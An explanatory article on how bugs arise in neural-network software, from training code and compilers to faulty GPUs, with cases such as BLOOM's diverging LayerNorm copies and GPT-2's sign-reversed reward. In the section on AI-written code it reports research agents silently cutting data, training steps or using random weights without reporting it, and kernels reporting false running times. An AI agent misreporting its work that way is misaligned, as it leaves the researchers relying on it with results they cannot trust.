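# Bugs in neural-network software: how they arise, why they surface outside training and testing, and what testing can show

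## What counts as a bug in a program learned from data?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers, which another program found by working through examples. Neural networks are used to read medical scans, steer cars and answer questions in chat windows, and like all software they have bugs. In ordinary programming, a bug is a mistake that someone can point to in the code. That definition does not fully fit a neural network, because nobody wrote the learned part. When a network misbehaves, the cause may be a wrong line of code, a badly chosen goal, or nothing that can be traced to a particular line.

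### Building and running a network

A neural network consists of layers of small units, called neurons, that do simple arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One popular rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), changes negative sums to zero and leaves other sums unchanged.

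*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) includes a toy network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a pair of numbers. The three neurons in the next layer have weights of 4, 0 and −1 for the first number and 1, −2 and 1 for the second. With all biases at zero, the input (0, 1) gives the sums 1, −2 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. Nine more weights then give 3, −2 and 8, which the ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 8. The network's answer is the label of the last-layer neuron with the largest value.

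Developers set a network's weights by training it on data, not by hand. They collect the data, such as photographs with correct labels, and choose a loss, which is a formula that scores how bad an output is. They also write training code that feeds examples through the network, computes the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many times. The result is a file of weights. Separate software, called serving code, loads the file, runs the network on users' inputs and passes the outputs to the rest of the product.

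Most of the surrounding software is conventional. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, wrote from experience at Google that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. Programmers can review all of that code, but printing out the network's weights doesn't help them much. For example, one of the nine weights in the toy network's second step is 9. For the input (0, 1), it adds 9 to the last sum, which a weight of −1 reduces to 8. For the input (1, 0), it multiplies a zero and has no effect. Its role depends on the input and on every other weight, and by 2019 real networks had hundreds of millions of weights. That year, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, blamed scale and lack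 of structure for the difficulty of adapting ordinary software testing to neural networks. Interpretability research tries to recover some meaning from the weights, but nobody can yet check them line by line.

### Defects, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable computers had settled most of the vocabulary before neural networks became common. The usual reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault, which programmers more often call a defect or a bug, is a flaw in the system. An error is a wrong value that the fault produces inside the running system. A failure occurs when wrong service reaches the user. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it or a redundant part compensates for it.

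A fault may also produce no error for a long time. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it. They observe that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive and depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Sculley and colleagues mention that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code still in its system behaved unexpectedly.

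Papers on machine learning do not all use the words this way. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) uses "error" for the programmer's mistake in the source code and "bug" for the resulting gap between required and actual behaviour, so an error comes before a fault instead of after it. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines a bug as any imperfection that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones, whether it lies in the data, the learning program or the framework (the underlying software library). The older scheme has an advantage for learned systems because it distinguishes a flaw from the occasion when someone suffers from it, which can come years later.

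All of these definitions lean on some idea of what the system should do. A specification is a statement of that, precise enough to check behaviour against. Verification compares the real system with its specification, and validation tries to establish that the specification captures what the people concerned wanted, as Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, put the distinction. In the engineers' shorthand, verification asks whether they built the system right and validation whether they built the right system. (Some writers, Huang and colleagues among them, keep "verification" for methods that come with a provable guarantee. The longer name "formal verification" avoids the confusion.)

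Avižienis and colleagues define failure by a system's intended function rather than by the written description of that function. A system can therefore pass verification, complying with its specification in every respect, and still fail because the specification was wrong. They accept the awkward consequence that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

### Three ways for an apple sorter to go wrong

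In an invented example, a fruit packer wants a network that classifies photographs of apples as "sound" or "bruised". The developers photograph several thousand apples, and a worker labels each one. The developers then train the network on some of the photographs and test it on the rest. The worker's label is the test oracle, the standard term for whatever decides whether a test output is right.

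Suppose the training code for an apple-sorting network reads each pixel as red, green, blue, while the camera software in the packing hall delivers blue, green, red. Every image has the right size and every value lies in the permitted range, so nothing crashes. But red apples look blue in the images the network receives, and it lets bruised ones through. This is an implementation defect, because the system differs from the one its builders meant to build. A defect like this, which gives wrong results without a crash, exception or warning, is commonly called a silent error.

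After the developers fix the colours, the packer still loses money because their loss function treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a batch of 1,000 apples contains 50 bruised ones. A network that catches 20 of them and rejects no sound apples makes 30 mistakes. A second network that catches 48 but rejects 60 sound apples makes 62, so training favours the first. But a bruised apple spoils its neighbours. If missing one costs the packer twenty times as much as wasting a sound apple, the first network's mistakes cost as much as 600 wasted sound apples per batch, and the second's as much as 100. The code does what the developers intended, but they chose the wrong objective.

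With a better loss, the sorter works well until the packer replaces the lamps. Under the new white light, the network passes bruised fruit. The developers had photographed most of the bruised apples in the evening, under yellowish light, so the tint predicted the label, and training produced weights that respond to the tint as well as to brown patches. The test photographs came from the same sessions, so testing did not reveal the problem. The change of lamps is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the mix of situations in training or testing and the mix in use. It exposed a learned weakness, which is wrong behaviour stored in the weights and not caused by a faulty line of code.

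Other cases like the lamp are well known. *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook, retells the urban legend of a military network that seemed to detect Russian tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. It also describes models for cancer prognosis that learned to use the scanner's ID number in the image, which helped them predict outcomes because mobile scanners are used for patients too sick to move.

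Verification could have caught the colour mix-up, because a pixel order is easy to specify and check. Validation could have caught the problem with the loss. The lamp problem doesn't fit clearly under either, because nobody would have thought to write "ignore the tint of the light" into a specification.

### Where the borders blur

Deciding what counts as a bug seems easy in the apple sorter example because the example states what everybody wanted. Real projects seldom have this in writing. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which uses automated driving as its example, lists missing requirements and design specifications among the characteristic problems of learned models. Seven years later, *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) still starts from the need for a systematic way to state such requirements.

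Sculley and colleagues point out that people turn to machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. The requirement "recognise a pedestrian", for example, is loose. Someone wheeling a bicycle across the road presumably counts, but a person on a scooter is less clear, and so is a life-size figure in an advertisement on the side of a bus. "Be helpful" is looser still. If a user asks a chatbot for a frank opinion of a poor business plan and gets encouragement, people will disagree about whether that is a defect or tact.

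Kroll and Berzins observe that in machine learning the choice of data and training objective implicitly supplies the specification, and they ask what anyone should verify a program against without an explicit one. Any packer would say that the apple sorter has a bug, because its network relies on the lamp. But if the photographs and the loss are the specification, the network meets it and the sorter has no bug.

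*Machine Learning in Production* concedes that it is hard to define when a shortcut like the scanner number is a fault. Relying on doctors' choice of scanner may be reasonable if that choice is also available when the model is in use and the model isn't meant to replace their judgement. Whether a model is defective can therefore depend on the hospital using it, even if its weights stay the same.

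One practical approach is to specify only part of the behaviour. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, and they propose lists of desirable properties to check, such as stable answers under tiny changes to the input, limits that rule out catastrophic actions, or agreement with the laws of physics. But they also equate the specification with "the intended functionality", and a list of properties differs from the intended functionality whenever it leaves something out.

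### Are adversarial examples bugs?

The best-known dispute over the word "bug" concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a network labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, the network labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that much of this apparent malfunction results from the network doing what it was trained to do.

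They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if it remains useful even when an adversary makes the worst change to each input within some small limit. Training for accuracy rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. If the data contain features that are useful but not robust, a network will rely on them, and an adversary can change inputs slightly to make those features point to the wrong class.

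To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection in ten classes, and chose a wrong class for each. They altered each image imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to the wrong class, then gave it that class as its label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when they had chosen the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and about 10% for guessing. It still scored 43.7% when the wrong class followed from the true one by a fixed rule, even though everything visible in the training images then pointed to the wrong answer. The imperceptible alterations must therefore carry real information about the classes.

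The replies narrowed the claim without overturning it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust cues had leaked into the random-class version and could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that they had designed the fixed-rule version to exclude this explanation. That seems right, since leaked cues in that version would favour the wrong class.

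In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples with no useful content. The method searches for a change to an image that fools one network but not ten others trained for the same task. Under one standard limit on the size of the change, these examples fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. Examples made in the usual way fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new examples, accuracy on normal photographs was 2.5%, against 23.7% with the usual kind. The changes in the new examples exploited quirks of a single network and taught the network trained on them nothing about the real classes.

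Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. Their point was that fixing bugs will not make the problem go away. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features should be called "useful" and proposes judging usefulness across several training methods instead of one.

This dispute is about causes. When a car misreads a stop sign, its passenger has suffered a failure, whether the misleading pattern was a predictive feature or an accident of one training run. People who use or regulate such systems need a word for that event that doesn't depend on its cause, and the 2004 vocabulary already provides "failure". The cause does matter for the repair. More data or less overfitting might fix the quirks of a single network, but they won't remove fragile features that are predictive, because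 developers train the network for accuracy and those features improve it. On that account, adversarial vulnerability is closer to a mistaken objective than to a learned weakness, and removing it may mean giving up some accuracy.

### Why repairs spread

Even when people agree that a learned program has a bug, they may not be able to fix it without changing the program's other behavior. A programmer who corrects a rounding mistake in an invoice program can usually test that function and whatever calls it, and leave the rest alone. For learned systems, Sculley and colleagues give the opposite rule, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets all the weights together, so a change in the distribution of one input can alter the weight the model gives to every other input. Adding or removing an input, changing a training setting, or selecting different data can have the same effect.

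For the apple sorter, the obvious fix for the lamp problem is to add photographs taken under white light and train again. The new network may work under the lamps but start rejecting a brownish variety that the old one classified correctly, even though nobody changed anything related to that variety.

Correcting or improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that takes its input from another system whose output is badly calibrated. The model has probably adjusted to the miscalibration during training, so when the other system's owners correct it without announcing the change, the model's predictions suddenly shift. Improving one model in a group that votes together can also make the group less accurate, if the improved model's remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

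A test result therefore applies only to the weights, code and inputs used in the test. Retraining produces a different program, which developers need to test again even if they meant to change nothing.

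## Where do the defects come from, and how often are they silent?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Building and running one takes far more software than the apple sorter needed, and programmers have left bugs in every layer of it. Many of these bugs stop the program with an error message, which is hard to overlook. Others are silent, meaning that the program keeps running with wrong numbers. Thousands of public bug reports make it fairly clear where the defects come from. It is harder to establish how often they are silent, because a bug is reported only after someone notices it.

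### From the data down to the chips

Training starts with data preparation. Developers need test examples that the model was not trained on. A mistake that lets the training and test sets overlap, known as data leakage, raises the test score, and people seldom look for a bug when a score goes up. Kapoor and Narayanan documented leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields, according to *scicode-lint* (2026). *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a study of the software that spreads a large model over many chips, describes a simpler mistake. The code that loads prompts in one framework, Colossal-AI, failed to advance through the data and loaded the same prompts repeatedly.

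Other code defines the network and loads any weights left from earlier training. Colossal-AI set up one model without loading its pretrained weights properly. A mistake like this may not stop the program, because it can multiply by random weights as easily as by trained ones. In DeepSpeed, Microsoft's framework, a bug affected the optimiser, the part of the training code that changes the weights. The size of each change depends on a setting called the learning rate, which developers usually vary on a schedule. DeepSpeed updated the rate after changing the weights instead of before, so the optimiser still used the default rate.

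Splitting training among chips can introduce new errors. Each chip uses its share of the data to compute gradients, which indicate how much and in which direction each weight should change, and the chips then combine their results. In Colossal-AI, a process that had finished exchanging its gradients cleared the whole shared store even if other processes were still using it, which could cause a crash or wrong numbers.

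Before a model runs, a compiler may translate its code into faster code for a particular chip. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that should return the next number from a list each time it runs, giving 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. After compilation it returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the compiler had saved a translated version of the model and reused it after the model's internal counter had moved on. In another bug, the compiler converted an intermediate value to a 16-bit format, which holds only about three significant digits, and this made the final output wrong.

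After training, an inference engine computes the model's outputs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in vLLM, a popular engine. A mistake in the formula that encodes each token's position in the text caused the model to produce unexpected tokens, although nothing was wrong with its weights. The chips that run the software can also miscalculate, even when the code is right.

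### What the issue trackers record

Liu and colleagues studied bugs in five popular inference engines whose code is public: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. Each project has an issue tracker, a public list where users report problems and developers discuss them. By December 2024, the five trackers held 2,488 closed reports with a bug label. Liu and colleagues took a random sample for each engine and removed feature requests and misunderstandings, which left 929 real bugs. They spent more than 500 hours sorting these by symptom and cause.

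Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms, unexpected outputs 13%, broken features 11%, abnormal speed or memory use 6%, and hangs 4%. The "silent error" category was the smallest, at 1% (12 cases).

That 1% understates how often defects are silent, because Liu and colleagues use the label only for internal faults that trigger no warning. In one example, a conversion tool turned a broken model file into another broken file without a warning. Most of the 122 unexpected outputs were also silent in the wider sense, since the engine produced wrong text or wrong probabilities and kept running. Together, the two categories make up about 14%.

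Even so, most of the wrong text in this sample was easy to notice. Of the 102 bugs that affected the text, 37 produced garbled characters, 20 produced meaningless sentences, 15 gave answers of abnormal length and 13 repeated themselves. Only 17 showed up as a difference between set-ups that should have agreed. By contrast, among the 70 silent bugs that *Ekka* (2026) covers, the most common symptom was plausible text with lower benchmark scores, at 43.8%.

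Yu and colleagues examined 308 bugs: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Nvidia's Megatron-LM. They included only closed reports that linked to an accepted fix. Crashes were again the most common symptom, followed by "incorrect functionality", in which the program runs normally but gives the wrong output. In 48% of cases, the fix changed ten lines or fewer.

Finding the right ten lines can be much harder. One DeepSpeed user reported warnings about a feature that was switched off, and the code that issues warnings was suspected. But the framework was actually sending numbers in one 16-bit format as if they were in another, which produced infinite gradients. Some bugs appear only at full scale. When a user with modest hardware tried to reproduce an error from a machine with eight high-end chips, the program hung for an hour.

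These counts include only bugs that somebody noticed and reported. Crashes are easy to notice, but to notice that a model answers 2% more questions wrongly, someone has to run a benchmark, compare the result with an earlier score, and suspect the software instead of the model. Both studies also left out open reports, which may include the hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues left out closed-source engines because their bug reports are not public. The true share of silent bugs is therefore probably higher than 14%, but we can't tell from these data how much higher.

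Company records miss some of the same kinds of defects. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. About 72% came with a clear error signal, and 11% were hangs, slowdowns or invalid values. The rest were restarts that engineers chose to make. The list would not include a job that finished on time with slightly wrong weights.

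### Wrong answers from a compiler

Li and colleagues studied silent bugs in the compiler of PyTorch, a library that many developers use to build neural networks. They collected 2,542 closed reports from April 2023 to April 2025 that mentioned the compiler, and kept 116 confirmed bugs with a known cause. In each, a compiled model gave wrong outputs without an error message. A bug of this type once kept the language model OLMo from training properly.

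Of 296 PyTorch reports that developers marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025, 57 (19.2%) were about wrong outputs from the compiler and 19.6% were about compiler crashes.

Of 1,582 ordinary closed reports about compiler bugs, 253 (16%) concerned wrong outputs, compared with 41% of the high-priority compiler reports. The two sets cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers consider a wrong output more serious than most other bugs once they know about it.

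Many of the bugs appeared only with particular inputs. Some operations went wrong only for extreme values, infinities or empty tables. Others failed when a programmer changed a default setting, for example by using a negative number to count a table's dimensions from the end. The largest group, 25 of the 116, involved code that overwrites values in memory that another variable also refers to. The list that got stuck at 5 went wrong only on the fifth run, so a test that ran the model once would have passed.

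Li and colleagues then tried five existing tools for testing such compilers on 77 of the bugs. They counted a bug as caught if one of a tool's tests failed before the developers' repair and passed afterwards. Together the five tools caught 26 bugs, or 33.8%, and the best two caught 12 each. None caught any of the 15 bugs in which the compiler had wrongly captured or reused the structure of a model.

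Most of these tools run a compiled model once and compare its output with that of the uncompiled version. They generate plenty of arithmetic but little of the ordinary Python code around it. They also missed bugs in operations they did test, because they had not tried the boundary settings or extreme numbers that trigger those bugs. Better inputs alone would not catch every bug. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine categories and concludes that no universal test oracle can reliably catch them all. Detecting a wrong gradient, for example, may require its own numerical check.

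Patterns from past bugs helped expose new ones in the PyTorch compiler, even though it is widely used and has a large test suite. Li and colleagues built AlignGuard, a tool that uses a language model to identify what triggered each past bug and add the same pattern to existing tests. Starting from 341 PyTorch tests that had revealed no wrong outputs, AlignGuard found 23 silent bugs that nobody had reported. The PyTorch developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority.

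### Why rounding hides small bugs

To find a wrong output, a tester has to decide whether two results are the same. This is harder than it sounds, because computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after every addition. The order of the additions can then change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines, uses an example with three numbers:

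(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The exact sum of 0.1 and 10²⁰ has 22 digits, but the usual 64-bit format keeps only about 16, so the 0.1 is lost. Neither result is a bug, since the computer followed the rules of its arithmetic both times.

A language model adds up long lists of products at every layer. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, split each list into parts and add the parts in parallel. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), standard software libraries choose the split based on the chip type and matrix size. Successive generations of Nvidia chips also round differently inside their matrix units, in ways Nvidia has not officially documented.

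Other users' requests can also affect the result. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the chip groups its additions, which can slightly change the sums. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences spread through the layers until the model picks a different token. Thinking Machines observed that the same prompt can get different answers even when the model always picks the most probable token. Willison (2025) quotes a passage attributing this mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size.

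These differences are large enough to affect test scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Accuracy varied across the combinations with BF16, a common 16-bit format, but hardly at all with 32-bit numbers. A small change in a benchmark score may therefore come from a bug or from adding numbers in a different order.

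Testers deal with rounding by accepting any output that is close enough to a reference. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describe a common rule for GPU code, which accepts an output k in place of the reference value r if

|k − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|.

If r is 1, anything from 0.98 to 1.02 passes. If r is 0.005, both 0 and −0.005 pass. Code that drops small values or reverses their sign can therefore look correct.

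A stricter rule catches more bugs but also rejects some correct programs. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment in which a tolerance tailored to each operation raised detections from 1,805 to 2,034 in 2,467 tests of deliberately faulty code, and false alarms from 0 to 20 in 1,882 tests of correct code.

Some bugs leave the output correct. *LARK* (2026), which uses computer-checked proofs to examine GPU code, revealed a data race in published code from the llm.c project. In a data race, parallel parts of a program use the same memory without a fixed order, so the value there can depend on timing. The llm.c program discards the affected value, so comparing outputs could not reveal the problem. The bug is harmless unless someone changes the code to use that value.

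### Chips that miscalculate

Correct software can still give wrong results on a faulty chip. When hardware miscalculates without any signal, engineers call it silent data corruption. The cause is often a hidden defect that affects results only under certain conditions, such as a particular temperature or workload, or after long use.

Such faults are rare in any one chip, but training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected GPU interruptions to silent corruption. These figures, too, cover only the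 corruption that someone detected.

Ma and colleagues studied how undetected corruption affects a model. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. They fixed the order of every instruction to rule out ordinary rounding differences. Healthy machines then produced identical results, so any difference had to come from faulty hardware.

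On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values in one part of the computation were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that experiment. Some wrong values were off by more than a hundred times the size of the correct value. But the resulting gradients differed from the correct ones by at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's overall size.

When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the loss on the faulty machines stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily apart. The rate of drift was similar on most machines, regardless of how often each one miscalculated. Ma and colleagues concluded that the errors mainly push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss then drives the weights apart.

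A hardware fault that changes the course of training does not necessarily make the model worse. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines. Their answers differed from the healthy models' answers no more than two healthy runs differed when they saw the training data in different orders. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on one question set, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 90.8% on healthy hardware. On other machines, a similar jump came earlier and training recovered. *TrainSDC* (2026) similarly reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while other errors bias later updates and do lasting damage.

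The experiment used one machine at a time, but real training runs combine results from many. Wan and colleagues warn that a corrupted gradient from one machine can contaminate the update on every other machine, which also makes the source hard to trace. In one case, ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty GPUs.

Checking for the fault can also make it rarer. One of Ma and colleagues' machines miscalculated only occasionally when they checked it after each part of the computation, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked less often. They think frequent checks reduced the load on the chips and therefore the number of errors. They also tried a checksum method for detecting errors and found it unreliable. They suggested repeating some of the work on other hardware and comparing the results.

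### Machine-learning code written by AI

Language models now write some of this software. Researchers have looked most closely at GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a GPU. Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 AI-written kernels from a public collection, all of which had passed the collection's own tests. They checked, for example, whether a kernel gave the same result on every run and worked for tables of different sizes. They found that 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% failed checks that don't depend on a numerical tolerance, so rounding could not explain those failures.

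Most of that 39.5% comes from a single fault. When a calculation has no valid result, such as 0 divided by 0, the chip produces a value called NaN, for "not a number". Of the 1,043 kernels that failed the checks without a tolerance, 868 turned a NaN or an infinity into an ordinary number. A kernel's author may never have meant it to handle such inputs, so not everyone would call this a bug. But engineers rely on NaNs as a warning that training has gone wrong, and these kernels can remove the warning. If this check is left out, the share of kernels that fails the checks without a tolerance falls to 8.7%, and 42.9% still break at least one rule. The 8.7% is the safest estimate of how many were plainly wrong.

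Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, also found high failure rates when they used 716 kernels to audit six existing programs that check AI-written kernels. Among the kernels that a checker had accepted and the audit could judge, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed, depending on the checker. However, the audit also failed kernels for calling a forbidden library or reporting a false running time, and the sample included kernels built as controls. The figures are therefore better evidence of weak checkers than of how often AI-written code gives wrong answers. According to *FastKernels* (2026), some losses of correctness appear only at the scale of a full model, so testing kernels one at a time misses them.

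These audits did not apply the same checks to comparable human-written kernels, so they cannot show whether AI makes more mistakes than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of general software, suggests the answer depends on the AI. It compared 33,596 code changes proposed by five AI agents with 4,027 proposed by people in the same projects, and followed the accepted changes for 90 days. On several measures, quality differed more among the agents than between agents and humans.

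AI agents that run whole experiments can also produce misleading results from code that works. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that when an experiment is difficult, an agent may use less data, fewer training steps or random weights without reporting the change. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found mismatches between the planned and actual experiments in 17.9% of cases for Claude Code, 20.5% for Codex and 33.3% for Kimi Code. Such a mismatch is an implementation defect, but a reviewer who reads only the code may miss it.

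## What happens when the training code is wrong?

When programmers fix a bug in ordinary software, the program usually works properly the next time it runs. Fixing a bug in training code may not fix a model already trained with it, because the weights keep the effects of every step that the bug spoiled. The developers must then either keep using a model they know to be flawed or pay to train it again.

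Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, gathered 88 silent training errors with known causes. About a third came from code that developers had written for their own models, and another third from the frameworks underneath. Mathematical routines, hardware and compilers caused most of the rest. Most of the 88 errors produced a model that was wrong or worse than it should have been.

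Some errors mainly wasted computation. One program resized its input images to 1024 × 1024 pixels instead of 224 × 224, so each step processed about 21 times as many pixels. A bug in the PyTorch compiler could stop a model's weights from changing while training carried on.

Rounding can have nearly the same effect. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a set-up in which the optimiser stored the weights in the 16-bit format BF16 and changed them by very small amounts. Near 0.02, BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000005 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% kept their old values, but the loss looked normal.

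### BLOOM's diverging copies

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights. A large collaboration organised by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, trained it on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Training used 384 GPUs for about three and a half months, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*.

A model of this size doesn't fit on one GPU, so the engineers used tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of a layer's weights, computes with that slice, and combines its result with those of the other GPUs. But each GPU kept a full copy of the LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. These layers contain less than 1% of the weights, so splitting them saves little memory. The copies start out identical and should stay identical, because every GPU should make the same change to its copy at every step.

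The error was in gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient so that one unusual batch of text cannot move the weights too far. *BLOOM* (2022) gives the limit as 1.0. The run used a new DeepSpeed optimiser that clipped the gradients of the unsliced layers on the first GPU only.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose two GPUs hold copies of a weight whose value is 2.0. Its gradient is 4, the clipping limit is 1, and the step size is 0.1. The first GPU cuts the gradient to 1 and changes the weight by 0.1 × 1, so its copy becomes 1.9. The second GPU uses the full gradient and changes the weight by 0.1 × 4, so its copy becomes 1.6. At the next step, the GPUs start from different values, and nothing in the code brings them back together. (Real clipping limits the size of the whole gradient, not of each number in it, and BLOOM's optimiser used a more elaborate rule than this, but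 the copies separate for the same reason.)

The loss and accuracy looked normal, probably because each GPU's slice of the next layer trained alongside that GPU's own copy and adapted to it. The resulting network differed slightly from the one the engineers had designed, but it worked as long as each slice stayed with the same copy.

Engineers eventually have to merge the pieces into one file, either to release the model or to divide it differently after a GPU fails. That file stores only one value for each weight. In the example, they could keep 1.9, 1.6 or a value in between, but any choice would be wrong for at least one slice.

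Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model spread over eight GPUs. Merging the copies changed the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. The damage grew while the bug remained, but the experiment is too small to show how much the bug would have damaged BLOOM.

BLOOM's engineers noticed the drift after ten days, by luck, while investigating another error. Three accounts agree on those ten days but differ on the repair time. The introduction to *Training with Confidence* gives 12 days for diagnosing and resolving the problem. A later passage gives nine days, after the first ten, for merging the weights and limiting the damage. Jiang and colleagues' conference slides give four more days for diagnosis and repair. Correcting the code may have been quicker than repairing the weights, which could explain part of the disagreement, but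 the three figures can't all refer to the same work.

Checking that all copies of the weight were equal could have caught the bug at the first step, when one copy was 1.9 and the other 1.6. A rule like this, which should hold at every step of a correct run, is called a training invariant. The loss is a poor substitute for this check because it goes up and down even in a correct run and combines the effects of every weight in the model. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that finds training invariants and checks them automatically.

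Even that rule would miss a bug similar to the one in BLOOM. *Plumbline* describes a set-up that split the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash over eight GPUs. The code summed one layer's gradients across the GPUs and then mistakenly summed the totals again, so the layer's weights received eight times their proper gradient. Because the second sum gives every GPU the same wrong number, the copies should remain equal. The loss still fell because the rest of the model was training normally. To find this bug, someone has to compare the gradient with one from a correct implementation.

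### GPT-2's reversed reward

While the BLOOM bug threatened to make a model worse at its intended task, a bug at OpenAI in 2019 gave a model a different task. The company was fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a positive tone. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People picked the best continuation from each set of four, and the developers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a text.

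A high score from the reward model is not enough, because a language model may find strange strings of words that score well and mean nothing. The developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from natural text. They maximise

R = r − βD

where r is the score from the reward model, D measures how far the model has drifted from the original GPT-2, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call the second term a KL penalty, after a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

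Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of R. Training then maximises −r + βD, which rewards both text that people dislike and drifting from natural language. The easiest way to get a high total is to write gibberish. If the programmer also reverses the sign of the penalty inside R, training maximises −r − βD. This still rewards text that people dislike, but drifting lowers the total again, so the text has to stay fluent.

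The invented numbers below show the difference, with β set to 0.5. Training favours the text with the highest total.

| Text | r | D | Correct: r − 0.5D | Whole sign reversed: −r + 0.5D | Penalty reversed too: −r − 0.5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Fluent, obscene sentence | −3 | 1 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 20 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the double reversal. It came from a refactor, a rewrite meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The company had told its labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the reversed training quickly taught the model to write nothing else.

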